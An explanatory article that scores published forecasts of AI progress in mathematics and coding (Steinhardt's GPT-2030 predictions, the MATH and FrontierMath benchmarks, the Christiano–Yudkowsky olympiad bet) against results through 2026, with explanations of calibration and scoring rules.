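# Forecasts of Superhuman AI Mathematics and Coding, Scored Against Results from 2023 to 2026

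## What was predicted in 2023 and how a forecast is scored

Since about 2021, researchers, forecasting tournaments and company leaders have published dated predictions of what artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do in mathematics and programming. Both skills suit forecasters because it is fairly easy to check whether a proof is valid or a program passes its tests. One of the most sweeping predictions appeared in *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), in which Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote that the language models of 2030 would likely be superhuman at both mathematics and programming.

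*Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that in October 2026 AI solved hundreds of the most important problems in mathematics, many of them open for decades. Steinhardt's forecast for 2030 may therefore have come true early, or he may have been right about something narrower than he claimed. The answer depends largely on what "superhuman" means and on how one scores a forecast that comes true ahead of time.

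A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions, write code and attempt proofs. A reasoning model is a language model trained further by trial and error (reinforcement learning), with developers rewarding correct solutions, so that it works through many intermediate steps before it answers. According to 80,000 Hours, the training of reasoning models was only taking off in 2024, so Steinhardt wrote without having seen one. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for marking them.

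### The forecast and its method

Steinhardt published his post less than three months after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4's coding and writing had surprised many people. A year earlier, Google's Minerva had turned out to be much better at mathematics than he and many competitive forecasters expected. He thought such surprises happen because people look at the best current system and add whatever improvements feel reasonable, which makes their forecasts too low in a fast-moving field. He proposed instead to measure how fast something has been changing, extend that rate forward, and then consider what might slow it down or speed it up.

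*Zeroth and First Order Forecasting* (Steinhardt, 2025), a set of slides for a Berkeley course, distinguishes forecasts that hold a quantity constant (zeroth-order) from forecasts that extend its recent growth (first-order). Zeroth-order forecasts often work well. A student who plans on seven hours of homework, but finished at three in the morning the last three times, would do better to assume that this week will resemble last week. The same assumption failed badly in February 2020, when anyone who expected April to look like February missed the pandemic. People who extended the growth in Covid cases saw it coming.

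A first-order forecaster still has to choose what to hold constant and which quantity to track. For an epidemic, assuming the same percentage growth each day works much better than assuming the same number of extra cases. In February 2020, the coming epidemic was visible in the trend in cases but not in the trend in hospital beds. Most trends also stop eventually. Early Covid cases doubled every 4.5 days, and at that pace the whole world population would have been infected within four months.

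Benchmark scores run into this limit quickly because no score can exceed 100%. On MATH, a benchmark of school contest problems, Steinhardt noted a gain of more than 30 points in a year, to 50%. A straight line at that slope passes 100% in under two years, so it can't give a forecast for 2030. To make a claim about mathematicians, he had to rely on judgement about what a model could do once it had solved the contest problems, however carefully he had measured the trend.

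He based his projection on benchmark trends, the empirical laws that relate a model's performance to its size and training, and estimates of future computing power and data. He called the resulting hypothetical system GPT2030. It would process words at five times the speed of human thought. The organisation that trained it would have enough computing power to run many copies at once, which at that speed could together do 1.8 million years of human work in 2.4 months. The copies could also share what they learned.

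He expected these advantages to matter most in mathematics, where research needs no laboratory and a computer or a colleague can check whether a proof works. The United States has about 3,000 mathematicians, so GPT2030 could simulate ten or more times the profession's annual output every few days. He predicted that GPT2030 would "outcompete most professional mathematicians" where work can be checked automatically, and that it could automate almost all mathematics research. He was more reserved about machine learning, where he thought models would run the experiments and draft the write-ups while graduate students and scientists chose the direction. He also expected that someone would have to reset or steer GPT2030 after it had done the equivalent of several human days of work.

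### The evidence available in 2023

For programming, Steinhardt could point to GPT-4's results on LeetCode, a website of practice problems for job interviews. GPT-4 beat a strong human baseline on 100 problems posted after the end of its training data. It had also passed mock interviews for several large technology companies. Some of the LeetCode problems may still have been in the training data (a problem known as contamination), because interview questions often circulate before the site lists them. GPT-4 did less well on the harder problems of Codeforces, a site for programming contests, where DeepMind's AlphaCode was about level with the median competitor. On the still harder APPS benchmark, the best score had risen from 7.8% to 25.5%, and the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was that it would reach 80% in 2027.

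His main evidence on mathematics was Minerva's score of 50% on MATH, which he rated above most human competitors. He thought several improvements would be easy to make: fewer arithmetic slips, better data, better methods for getting a model to write out its steps, and automatic translation of ordinary mathematics into a form that a computer can check. The median Metaculus forecast for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, was 2028. He had no trend to extend for research-style work, but he expected GPT2030 to be better than most professional mathematicians at proving well-posed theorems. He specifically gave a 50% probability that it would outdo the median member of a university mathematics faculty on theorems in combinatorics.

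He gave less evidence for hacking and did not measure its rate of progress. He expected it to improve along with coding, and noted that a model can search large bodies of code more patiently than a person and that people had already used ChatGPT to write malware. The evidence for factual recall was already strong. GPT-4 scored 86% on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from high-school to professional level, and he thought its breadth of knowledge probably exceeded that of any living person, even after allowing for contamination.

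A more general argument underlay the separate cases. Evolution shaped humans to see and move, but hardly at all to do algebra. Models will therefore probably surpass people at mathematics and programming before they match them at tasks like understanding video, and he saw no strong reason for progress to level off near human level. The argument supports a prediction about the order of these events, but not about when they will happen.

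He called all this his "median bet" and acknowledged that it might be wrong. He doubted that the model of 2030 would be just GPT-4 with modest improvements.

### Better than whom?

"Superhuman" can mean better than most people, better than working professionals, or better than the best person alive. Depending on the definition, the same results could have justified calling AlphaCode superhuman, roughly human or far below human in 2023. It performed about as well as the median Codeforces competitor, which made it easily better than most people, since most people cannot program. How it compared with professionals was unclear, because many Codeforces competitors are students and contest puzzles are only a small part of a programmer's job. It was far worse than the best person.

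Steinhardt used "superhuman" in all three ways. He compared Minerva with most contestants, and he made a fairly exact comparison with professionals when he described what he expected in theorem proving. He took a score of 80% on APPS to exceed "all but the very best humans", and he compared GPT-4's breadth of knowledge with that of every living person. His headline about superhuman mathematics is best read as a claim about professionals, since that is how he explained it. His headline about coding is less clear and can be scored generously or strictly.

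Researchers have tried to standardize terms such as "superhuman", but they still use them inconsistently. *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) compares a system only with adults who already have the skill. A "competent" system reaches the 50th percentile of those adults, an "expert" one the 90th and an "exceptional" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms every human. The paper classes AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's leading Go players, as "exceptional", but *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) calls it superhuman in its domain. *Levels of AGI* also departs from its own rule when it rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as "expert" because most people cannot draw as well. The rule calls for a comparison with people who can draw.

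Definitions of superhuman AI also differ in breadth. Genewein and colleagues think current models are already superhuman in many respects, but they reserve the term "superintelligence" for a system that surpasses large, well-organised groups of experts at virtually everything. Steinhardt's claim was only about specific tasks. Jacob Hilton, writing for mathematicians on the forum LessWrong, assumes systems that are vastly more capable than humans at every mathematical task, including theory building and explanation. A proof of a famous conjecture would come much closer to meeting Steinhardt's standard than Hilton's.

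### Medians, percentiles and calibration

A useful forecast gives the possible outcomes and a probability for each. The median, or 50th percentile, is the value that the forecaster thinks the result is equally likely to fall above or below. Steinhardt's estimate of GPT2030's speed had a median of five times human speed and a range from half to twenty times, which he defined as his 25th to 75th percentiles. He therefore gave a one-in-four chance that the model would be slower than half human speed and a one-in-four chance that it would be faster than twenty times human speed. He added that the range was probably too narrow.

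Forecasters are calibrated when their probabilities match how often things happen. About a fifth of the events they give a 20% chance should occur, and about half of the true values should fall within 50% ranges like Steinhardt's. Calibration can be judged only over many forecasts, and the most common error is making ranges too narrow. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) checked predictions from the summer of 2022 for the best MMLU score a year later. The result, 86.4%, was at the 66th percentile of his own forecast, slightly higher than he expected but well within his range. It was far outside the range that participants on the forecasting site Hypermind had thought possible; their median in July 2022 was 72.5%.

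Someone also has to decide what happened. This step is called resolution, and a good question sets the rules for it in advance. Steinhardt's rule was to use the highest accuracy credibly claimed for any machine-learning system by 30 June 2023. Looser wording makes a question harder to resolve, even when the forecaster is also the judge. In January 2026 the newsletter Planned Obsolescence published a prediction that AI would be unable to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Later that year, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), in the same newsletter, found the outcome ambiguous, although the prediction had seemed clearly wrong amid news of AI proving one theorem after another.

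### Brier scores and bits of surprise

A scoring rule measures, as a number, how far a forecast was from what happened. Suppose that in 2023 a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a language model will win a certain programming contest by the end of 2025, and a model wins it. The forecaster thought a win was unlikely, but was less wrong than someone who gave it no chance.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 20% forecast for an event that happens scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. Surprise, measured in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. In the same example it is −log₂(0.2), or about 2.3 bits. A fair coin toss carries one bit of surprise, and each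 halving of the probability adds another. The teaching note *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) gives both formulas but uses natural logarithms, which changes only the unit of surprise.

| Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Bits if it happens | Brier score if it does not | Bits if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 2.32 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 2.32 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
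| 1% | 0.98 | 6.64 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The squaring and the logarithm may look fussy, but simpler rules go wrong. Zhang and Ding, in *Scoring Rules*, a chapter for a forecasting course, consider a rule that pays forecasters the probability they gave to whatever happened. Someone who believes in a 60% chance of snow and says so can expect 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points. By claiming to be certain of snow, the same person can expect 0.6 points. The rule therefore pays people to exaggerate. Under the Brier score, someone who believes the probability is p and states q can expect a penalty of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². The slope of that expression with respect to q is 2(q − p), which is zero only at q = p, so an honest forecast gives the lowest expected penalty. The logarithmic rule has the same property, and Zhang and Ding call such rules strictly proper. (They add up the squares for both outcomes,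 which doubles each Brier score, to 1.28 in the contest example, and leaves every ranking as it was.)

The two measures diverge when an event happens that a forecaster nearly ruled out. Forecasts of 1% and 0.1% then get almost the same Brier score, 0.98 and 0.998, but score 6.6 and 10 in bits. Bits are therefore more informative for judging sceptics who gave AI achievements almost no chance, while the Brier score penalises a single bad miss less.

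A median forecast is hard to score on its own. If Steinhardt's bet amounts to a 50% chance of a model at least as capable as GPT2030, it gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of one bit whatever happens, the same as a coin toss. It can earn credit only by comparison with what other people were predicting at the time.

### When the event comes early

A forecast that AI will reach some level "by 2030" comes true if AI reaches it in 2026, but a forecast with a median date of 2030 may still have been too slow. Suppose that in 2023 a forecaster gives an achievement a 10% chance by the end of 2025 and a 50% chance by the end of 2030, a sceptic gives it 1% and 10%, and it happens in 2025. The forecaster does better than the sceptic on the 2030 question, with 1 bit of surprise against 3.3, so the claim that AI could do this within the decade looks good. But the forecaster underestimated the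 speed, and does worse on the 2025 question than a bolder colleague who said 40%, with 3.3 bits against 1.3.

Underestimating the speed of progress is a real error. Anyone who planned around 2030 had years less than they thought, and if a forecaster's rate of progress was too low for one achievement, other dates based on that rate are suspect too. Hilton wrote that superhuman mathematical AI would plausibly arrive in the late 2020s or early 2030s, and about a year later judged that he had, if anything, underestimated the pace. A mid-January forecast at Planned Obsolescence of the length of software tasks AI could complete half the time already looked clearly too cautious by early March.

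An event can also happen earlier than forecast because it was a poor test. Forecasters choose an event because they think it indicates some wider ability, but a machine may achieve it with much less of that ability than a person would need. The early date is then stronger evidence of a weak test than of fast progress. Deciding which explanation is right requires checking how the system succeeded and whether it can also do the harder things that people assumed would come with that success.

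### How little one outcome proves

Events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance happen one time in five. The contest forecast above therefore does not prove poor judgement, and a rival who said 60% has not shown much skill. The rival gave the outcome three times the probability, which is about 1.6 bits of evidence. Someone who trusted the two equally beforehand would now favour the rival by three to one. If they had favoured the first forecaster by nine to one because of a longer record, they would still favour that forecaster by three to one.

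In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2022) calculated in advance how a public disagreement with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky would be scored. Christiano gave one event a probability of 8%, and Yudkowsky gave it 16%. If it happened, Yudkowsky would earn one bit of credit. If it did not, Christiano would earn about an eighth of a bit, because 92% is only slightly more than 84%. Christiano called such updates slow going and wanted a bigger portfolio of bets. He also granted that even one bit might be too much, since each of them had thought about the question for only a few hours and the bet was a poor test of their deeper views.

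Small differences in forecasting skill take many questions to show. If events happen 30% of the time, a forecaster who always says 30% gains on average only 0.04 bits per question over one who always says 20%. After a hundred questions, the better forecaster leads by about four bits, or odds of roughly 16 to one. AI forecasts are also less independent than that calculation assumes, because a single new training method can raise scores on a dozen benchmarks in the same year, and everyone who expected slow progress is then wrong a dozen times for the same reason. Steinhardt attached the caveat "N=2" when he reported that his forecasts for two benchmarks had held up well.

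## Forecasts of scores on mathematics benchmarks

Forecasts of benchmark scores are unusually easy to check because the result is a number and the forecaster has to name a date. MATH, the set of school contest problems that much of Steinhardt's case relies on, has the longest record. When his research group released it in 2021, the best model solved 6.9% of the problems. At least one person told the group that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

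### The first forecasts of MATH

In August 2021 the group opened a contest on Hypermind, which pays forecasters under a proper scoring rule. According to *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022), forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score on MATH and three other benchmarks on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, with larger payouts for the later years. On MATH, forecasters expected 12.7% in 2022 and about 52% in 2025. Steinhardt found the 2025 figure surprisingly high, and wrote at the time that his own range might not have reached 50%.

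Google's Minerva then scored 50.3%, close to the forecast for 2025 and far out in the tail of the forecast for 2022. Google published the result on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. The previous best score was about 7%, so if the paper had come out a day later, the 2022 forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too optimistic. The longer-range forecasts would still have been too low, because by June 2023 the best score was well above the forecast for 2025.

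Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution they could enter, which may have made some ranges too narrow. But Eli Lifland, a participant with a good general forecasting record, thought that 50.3% would very likely have exceeded his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a particular interest in AI, for a separate forecast of the score in 2026. Samotsvety could draw its distribution in any shape, and the 2022 result still fell at about the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026.

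A commenter on Steinhardt's post argued that the forecast ranges should have been wider because so few people had yet tried their models on MATH. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the first paper. The commenter seems right, and wider ranges would also have helped on the other benchmarks. Scores on MMLU and on a test of video understanding rose faster than forecast, while image classifiers became robust to deliberate interference more slowly.

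### Steinhardt's forecast for mid-2023

Steinhardt urged other researchers to publish their own forecasts, and he published his in July 2022. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) grew out of a one-hour meeting with his research group, who estimated the best MATH score for 30 June 2023 in several ways and then combined the estimates.

They looked first at how Minerva might improve. Minerva wrote many solutions to each problem and gave the most common final answer, which raised its score by almost 17 points because wrong answers vary more than correct ones. A smaller version of the model produced a correct solution to at least 68% of the problems within 256 attempts each, so a better way of choosing among the attempts could add a lot. More mathematical training data, better prompts and a better-trained underlying model would probably each add a few points. Steinhardt's median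 estimate of the total gain was 21 points, which would bring the score to 71%.

He also calculated that the best score had risen by 2.9 points a month, which would bring it to 85.1% after another year. But on other benchmarks, slower gains had usually followed a large early jump, so he guessed that progress would continue at 60% of its former pace, which again gave 71%. From the rate at which companies published important language models, he estimated a 12% chance that nobody would make any real progress.

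He then raised his median to 73%, partly because he had underestimated progress before and partly because the Metaculus median was 74%. His 10th percentile was 55% and his 90th was 90%.

The result was 69.6%, from a version of GPT-4 that researchers had trained further on mathematics. This was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, about halfway between his 33rd percentile (66%) and his median (73%). The score rose 19 points, which was about 55% of the gain the old pace would have produced, while he had guessed 60%. A forecast of no change would have missed by 19 points, and a straight-line extension of the trend would have missed by more than 15. Most of the accuracy of Steinhardt's forecast came from his judgement of how much progress would slow, which he could base only on the history of other benchmarks.

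The rules also lowered the result. The same researchers had a method for choosing among attempts that scored about ten points higher, but they had trained it on data that the rules excluded. If it had counted, the result would have been near 80%, above Steinhardt's median but below his 80th percentile. Steinhardt was also the judge of ambiguous cases, and admitted that it was "perhaps a bit sketchy" to both make and resolve a forecast.

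Steinhardt's advantage over the other forecasters on MATH was small. His median was 3.4 points too high, and Metaculus was 4.4 points too high. The Hypermind median, which stood at 64.1% when he published, was 5.5 points too low. Steinhardt thought Hypermind had the best of the three forecasts because its forecasters had spread their probability over a narrower range that still included the result.

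### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Other forecasts of MATH came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The tournament's 169 participants were either superforecasters, meaning generalists with a strong record on earlier questions, or experts in one of its subjects. It had 172 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The organisers wanted to find out whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds, and whether good near-term forecasters hold different views about the risk of human extinction. They gave participants incentives to forecast accurately and to argue persuasively, as the institute's *Assessing Near-Term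 Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains.

Participants made an initial forecast, typically in July, and a final one in October. In the first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, less than five points above Minerva's existing score. Steinhardt thought they had failed to anticipate Minerva, and that some may have run out of time to account for it. The superforecasters raised their forecasts considerably in the second round. By then, at least one participant had cited the Hypermind contest, where the forecast was 12.7% and the result was 50.3%, as a warning against underestimating progress.

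In 2023 Steinhardt ranked all these forecasters on their MATH and MMLU forecasts combined. He put Metaculus and himself first, about level, followed by the XPT's AI experts, the XPT's superforecasters, and Hypermind, which came last because of its miss on MMLU.

Steinhardt had to judge the XPT groups' forecasts without a result, since the organisers had asked only about 2024 and 2030. In place of a result, he used a newer Metaculus forecast because it drew on an extra year of data. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the 2024 score on MATH would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, a 15% chance that it would exceed the experts', and a 7% chance that it would exceed Steinhardt's own. The ideal figure was 5%. Steinhardt and the experts had almost the same median, about 80%, but he gave very high scores more probability, which he credited to practice at calibration.

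The 2024 result later confirmed his ranking of the two XPT groups. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecasters had given the MATH outcome a probability of 9.3% and the domain experts 21.4%. Those probabilities correspond to 3.4 and 2.2 bits of surprise. The experts' forecasts were also better on the olympiad question, MMLU, and QuALITY, a reading comprehension test.

The experts' lead is modest. The MATH outcome favours them by about 2.3 to one, and the other language benchmarks are not independent evidence. Over all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50.

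Individual participants also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. The result is therefore at most weak support for Steinhardt's advice to extrapolate. On MATH, a forecast of no change would have been badly wrong.

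### How MATH ran out

In July 2022, the Metaculus median forecast for MATH was 83% for mid-2024 and 88% for mid-2025, according to Steinhardt. The best score had reached 94.8% by 1 January 2025, when Metaculus resolved Barnett's (2021) question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*. Models therefore passed the mid-2025 forecast at least six months early, although the crowd's one-year forecast had been slightly too high. The closing forecast on Barnett's question was 95%, but forecasters could revise it until the last day, so its accuracy is little evidence of foresight.

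Barnett's question page does not name the model that scored 94.8% or specify whether the score was for the full test or a subset. Developers sometimes report MATH scores on a sample of 500 problems, which takes less compute. The difference matters little here because a score near 95% on a random sample of 500 has a standard error of about one percentage point, and the result beat the 2022 forecast by almost seven points.

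Forecasters argued more about tools. In August 2023, GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH using a program that let it write and run code. Some readers of Steinhardt's posts objected that the contests behind MATH forbid calculators, and that a short script can try a thousand possible answers to a problem meant to require insight. Others saw no reason to forbid a model from running code. A forecast of 84% in 2024 could be on time or a year late, depending on whether scores obtained by running code counted.

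Steinhardt had approximated expert performance on MATH as 90%. By that standard, models were superhuman at short-answer school contest problems by the end of 2024, and the benchmark was no longer useful for distinguishing the leading models.

### The AI Digest survey and FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, released FrontierMath in November 2024 and designed it to last longer than earlier benchmarks. It asked more than 60 mathematicians to write new problems and keep them unpublished. Every problem has an answer that a computer can check. The leading models at first solved less than 2% of the problems.

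FrontierMath problems come in tiers of difficulty. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, compares Tier 1 with hard undergraduate and olympiad problems, Tier 2 with advanced graduate work, and Tier 3 with the exploratory problems of early doctoral research. After seeing some of the hardest problems, the mathematician Terence Tao called them extremely difficult and thought AI might be unable to solve them for several more years.

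Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, invited readers to forecast AI scores on several benchmarks at the end of 2025. It recruited mainly through its posts on X and its monthly newsletter, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, describes the respondents as fairly junior. Of the respondents, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. A few well-known forecasters also took part, including Ajeya Cotra, who came third, and Peter Wildeford, who came 14th.

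The survey's respondents were much more inclined than the general public to expect rapid progress. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. The best score was 2% when the survey began. Within weeks, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, which raised the best score to 24%.

The near-perfect median of 40% is less impressive than it looks, because it pools two groups that missed in opposite directions. According to Epoch AI, people who answered before that announcement had a median about 30% below the eventual result, and those who answered after it had a median about 10% too high. The later group was closer, but it had already seen the largest single jump of the period.

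The respondents' ranges are better evidence of skill. Of the 132 people who gave a usable 80% interval for FrontierMath, 76.5% gave one that contained the result, close to the 80% expected of well-calibrated forecasters. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher forecasts for FrontierMath than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall across the survey's benchmarks. The median forecast for the survey's software benchmark was somewhat too high.

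Several people who followed the subject closely expected a much higher score. On Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025* (2024), the median forecast of 15 people was at one point 65.7%, with a middle range of 52% to 78.5%. The result was well below that range. In May 2025, a writer at Epoch AI had predicted that the score would clearly exceed 50%, and thought 75% was a reasonable forecast. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that could handle graduate mathematics might solve three-quarters of the test.

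The writer later blamed the forecast's error on two mistakes. One was relying on the tiers, which do not separate what models can do from what they can't, partly because a model can sometimes reach the answer to a hard problem by an informal shortcut. The other was being too optimistic after o3's large gain. o3's 24% score came from OpenAI's own evaluation, while the survey's final figure came from Epoch, which tends to get lower scores. Epoch's best score for o3 was 18.7%, so the year's gain was about 22 points when measured by Epoch throughout, not 17.

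The test also contained errors that nobody had allowed for. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Two language models looked for suspicious problems, and mathematicians checked each one. Epoch released a second version on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), it had addressed errors in 42% of the original problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. A model that solves a problem gets no credit if the official answer is wrong, so the 40.7% score at the end of 2025 probably underestimated what models could do. The optimists may therefore have been less wrong about ability than about the score. The survey's median still counts as accurate, since respondents had to predict the score as Epoch measured it.

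### From 41% to saturation

Epoch added a harder Tier 4 in July 2025. Most of its authors were mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers. According to henry, each spent some weeks on a small research project in their own field and turned the result into one problem with a checkable answer. The set had 50 problems, and Epoch warned on its website that AI might not solve some of them for decades.

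The table gives the best scores since then. Version 1 is the original set of problems and version 2 the corrected one.

| Date | Model | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best at the launch of Tier 4 | – | about 5% | 1 |
| End of 2025 | Best so far | 41% | 19% | 1 |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | – | 31% | 1 |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 50% | 38% | 1 |
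| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 87% | 88% | 2 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | – | 98% | 2 |

The corrections partly explain the jump in scores between early 2026 and June. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which reports the scores for Claude Fable 5, notes that scores rose across the board on version 2 while the ranking of models stayed similar. The corrections cannot explain the rise within version 1, where the best Tier 4 score went from about 5% to 38% in well under a year.

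OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's Tier 4 score as 98%. The more exact figure, 97.6%, is consistent with 40 correct answers on Epoch's 41 private problems. Astra also solved the one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, so at least one model has now solved each problem in the set. This took 14 months, rather than the decades mentioned in the warning.

Tao's expectation was vaguer, but he also underestimated the pace of progress. Claude Fable 5 reached 87% on Tiers 1–3 about 19 months after the benchmark's release. Tier 3 makes up roughly a quarter of those problems, so even if all the model's mistakes were in Tier 3, it would have solved nearly half of that tier. Neither Tao nor Epoch gave a probability, so their statements have no Brier score.

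### What a correct answer shows

On FrontierMath a model can reason at length and run Python code, within a limit of a million tokens (words or parts of words). It then submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number or a formula. A correct answer earns one point and anything else zero. Epoch AI's description of the test also includes an instruction for the model to explain its reasoning, but the explanation doesn't affect the score.

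Marking only the final answer is fast, cheap and impartial, and a blind guess is very unlikely to succeed when the answer is, say, a twelve-digit number. It is a weaker test of whether the model understood the problem or could have convinced a mathematician that its answer was right.

Contamination is the most familiar worry. MATH has been public since 2021, so its problems and solutions could easily enter a model's training data even if developers try to keep them out. FrontierMath's problems are mostly private, but OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to much of it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI then had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, with solutions to 237 of them, and 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, with their solutions. Epoch withheld the rest, so results on the two sets can be compared. If access helped OpenAI's models,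 they should do better on the material OpenAI has.

On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% and 55% respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. GPT-5.2 Pro had earlier solved five of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI held and ten of the 20 that it did not, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. These samples are too small to rule out a slight advantage from OpenAI's access. But memorised solutions can't explain the Tier 4 scores, because both models did better on the problems that OpenAI had never seen.

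Shortcuts are a more serious problem for anyone using the score to measure mathematical ability. For example, a model asked to count certain patterns on a very large grid can count them by brute force on a few small grids, find a formula that fits, and apply it to the large one. The answer may well be right even though the model has not shown that the formula holds beyond the cases it counted. Models had solved only three Tier 4 problems when Epoch launched the tier, and henry reports that those solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models had not justified.

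Models can also find another kind of shortcut in the literature. They may search the web during the test, which Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* defends because the problems are unpublished and mathematicians look things up too. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author did not know of the preprint. Finding it was useful, as it would have been for a human researcher, but the author meant to test a different skill.

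Shortcuts seem to explain less of the most recent results. Jay Pantone, a mathematician at Marquette University, wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved. He said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to his own. That is good evidence about one problem and one model, but someone had to read the solution to get it, because a score doesn't show how a problem was solved.

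Even a perfect score on FrontierMath would not show whether a model can prove new theorems, as Steinhardt had predicted models would, because each problem's author already knew the answer. In September 2026 Epoch introduced a test without that limitation. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Burnham, 2026) presents 68 significant problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved as of August. A model has to prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget, using Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It cannot score by guessing a number, and there is no official solution to memorise.

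GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 Erdős problems in the same month that it scored 98% on Tier 4. Unlike Tier 4, the Erdős problems require a proof, and mathematicians had tried and failed to solve many of them, while a specialist had solved every Tier 4 problem within a few weeks. The budget also limits how long a model can keep trying. OpenAI reported at the time that Astra had already helped to solve long-standing open problems, so the low score does not mean that it was incapable of research mathematics.

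## Forecasts of an olympiad gold medal by 2025

A forecast that an AI will win a gold medal by a certain date is either right or wrong, whereas a forecast of a benchmark score can miss by a few points. Careful forecasters therefore attach a probability to the medal forecast. Two announcements in July 2025 settled forecasts of this kind made over several years.

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), school students tackle three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours per day. They write proofs worth up to seven points each, for a maximum score of 42. The top half of contestants receive medals. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that about 8% of contestants receive gold. Shortly before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* noted that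 no AI system had yet reached a gold-medal score.

### What forecasters expected

In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky looked for predictions about AI on which they clearly disagreed. They settled on whether an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025, if it was built before the contest and kept to the contest's time limits. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more without having studied the question. Christiano raised his estimate to 8% after looking up old problems and medal thresholds.

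Christiano published both numbers in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* and explained his own in the discussion. He reasoned that an AI would get four attempts, that one of those papers might suit a machine, and that solving four of the six problems is sometimes enough for gold. He gave an AI only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem. Some readers thought both forecasts were too low. One gave 30% on intuition alone, and another believed that most people working in deep learning would go higher than 16%. Christiano guessed that most AI academics would agree with him, but he wasn't sure.

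Participants in the XPT answered a similar question later in 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecasters gave gold by 2025 a probability of 2.3%, and the domain experts gave it 8.6%. By the tournament's final round, one of the four olympiads in Christiano's question had passed without an AI gold, which justifies a somewhat lower forecast than his. It hardly justifies the superforecasters' figure, which was less than a third of his, because Minerva had raised the best MATH score by more than 40 points since he made his forecast.

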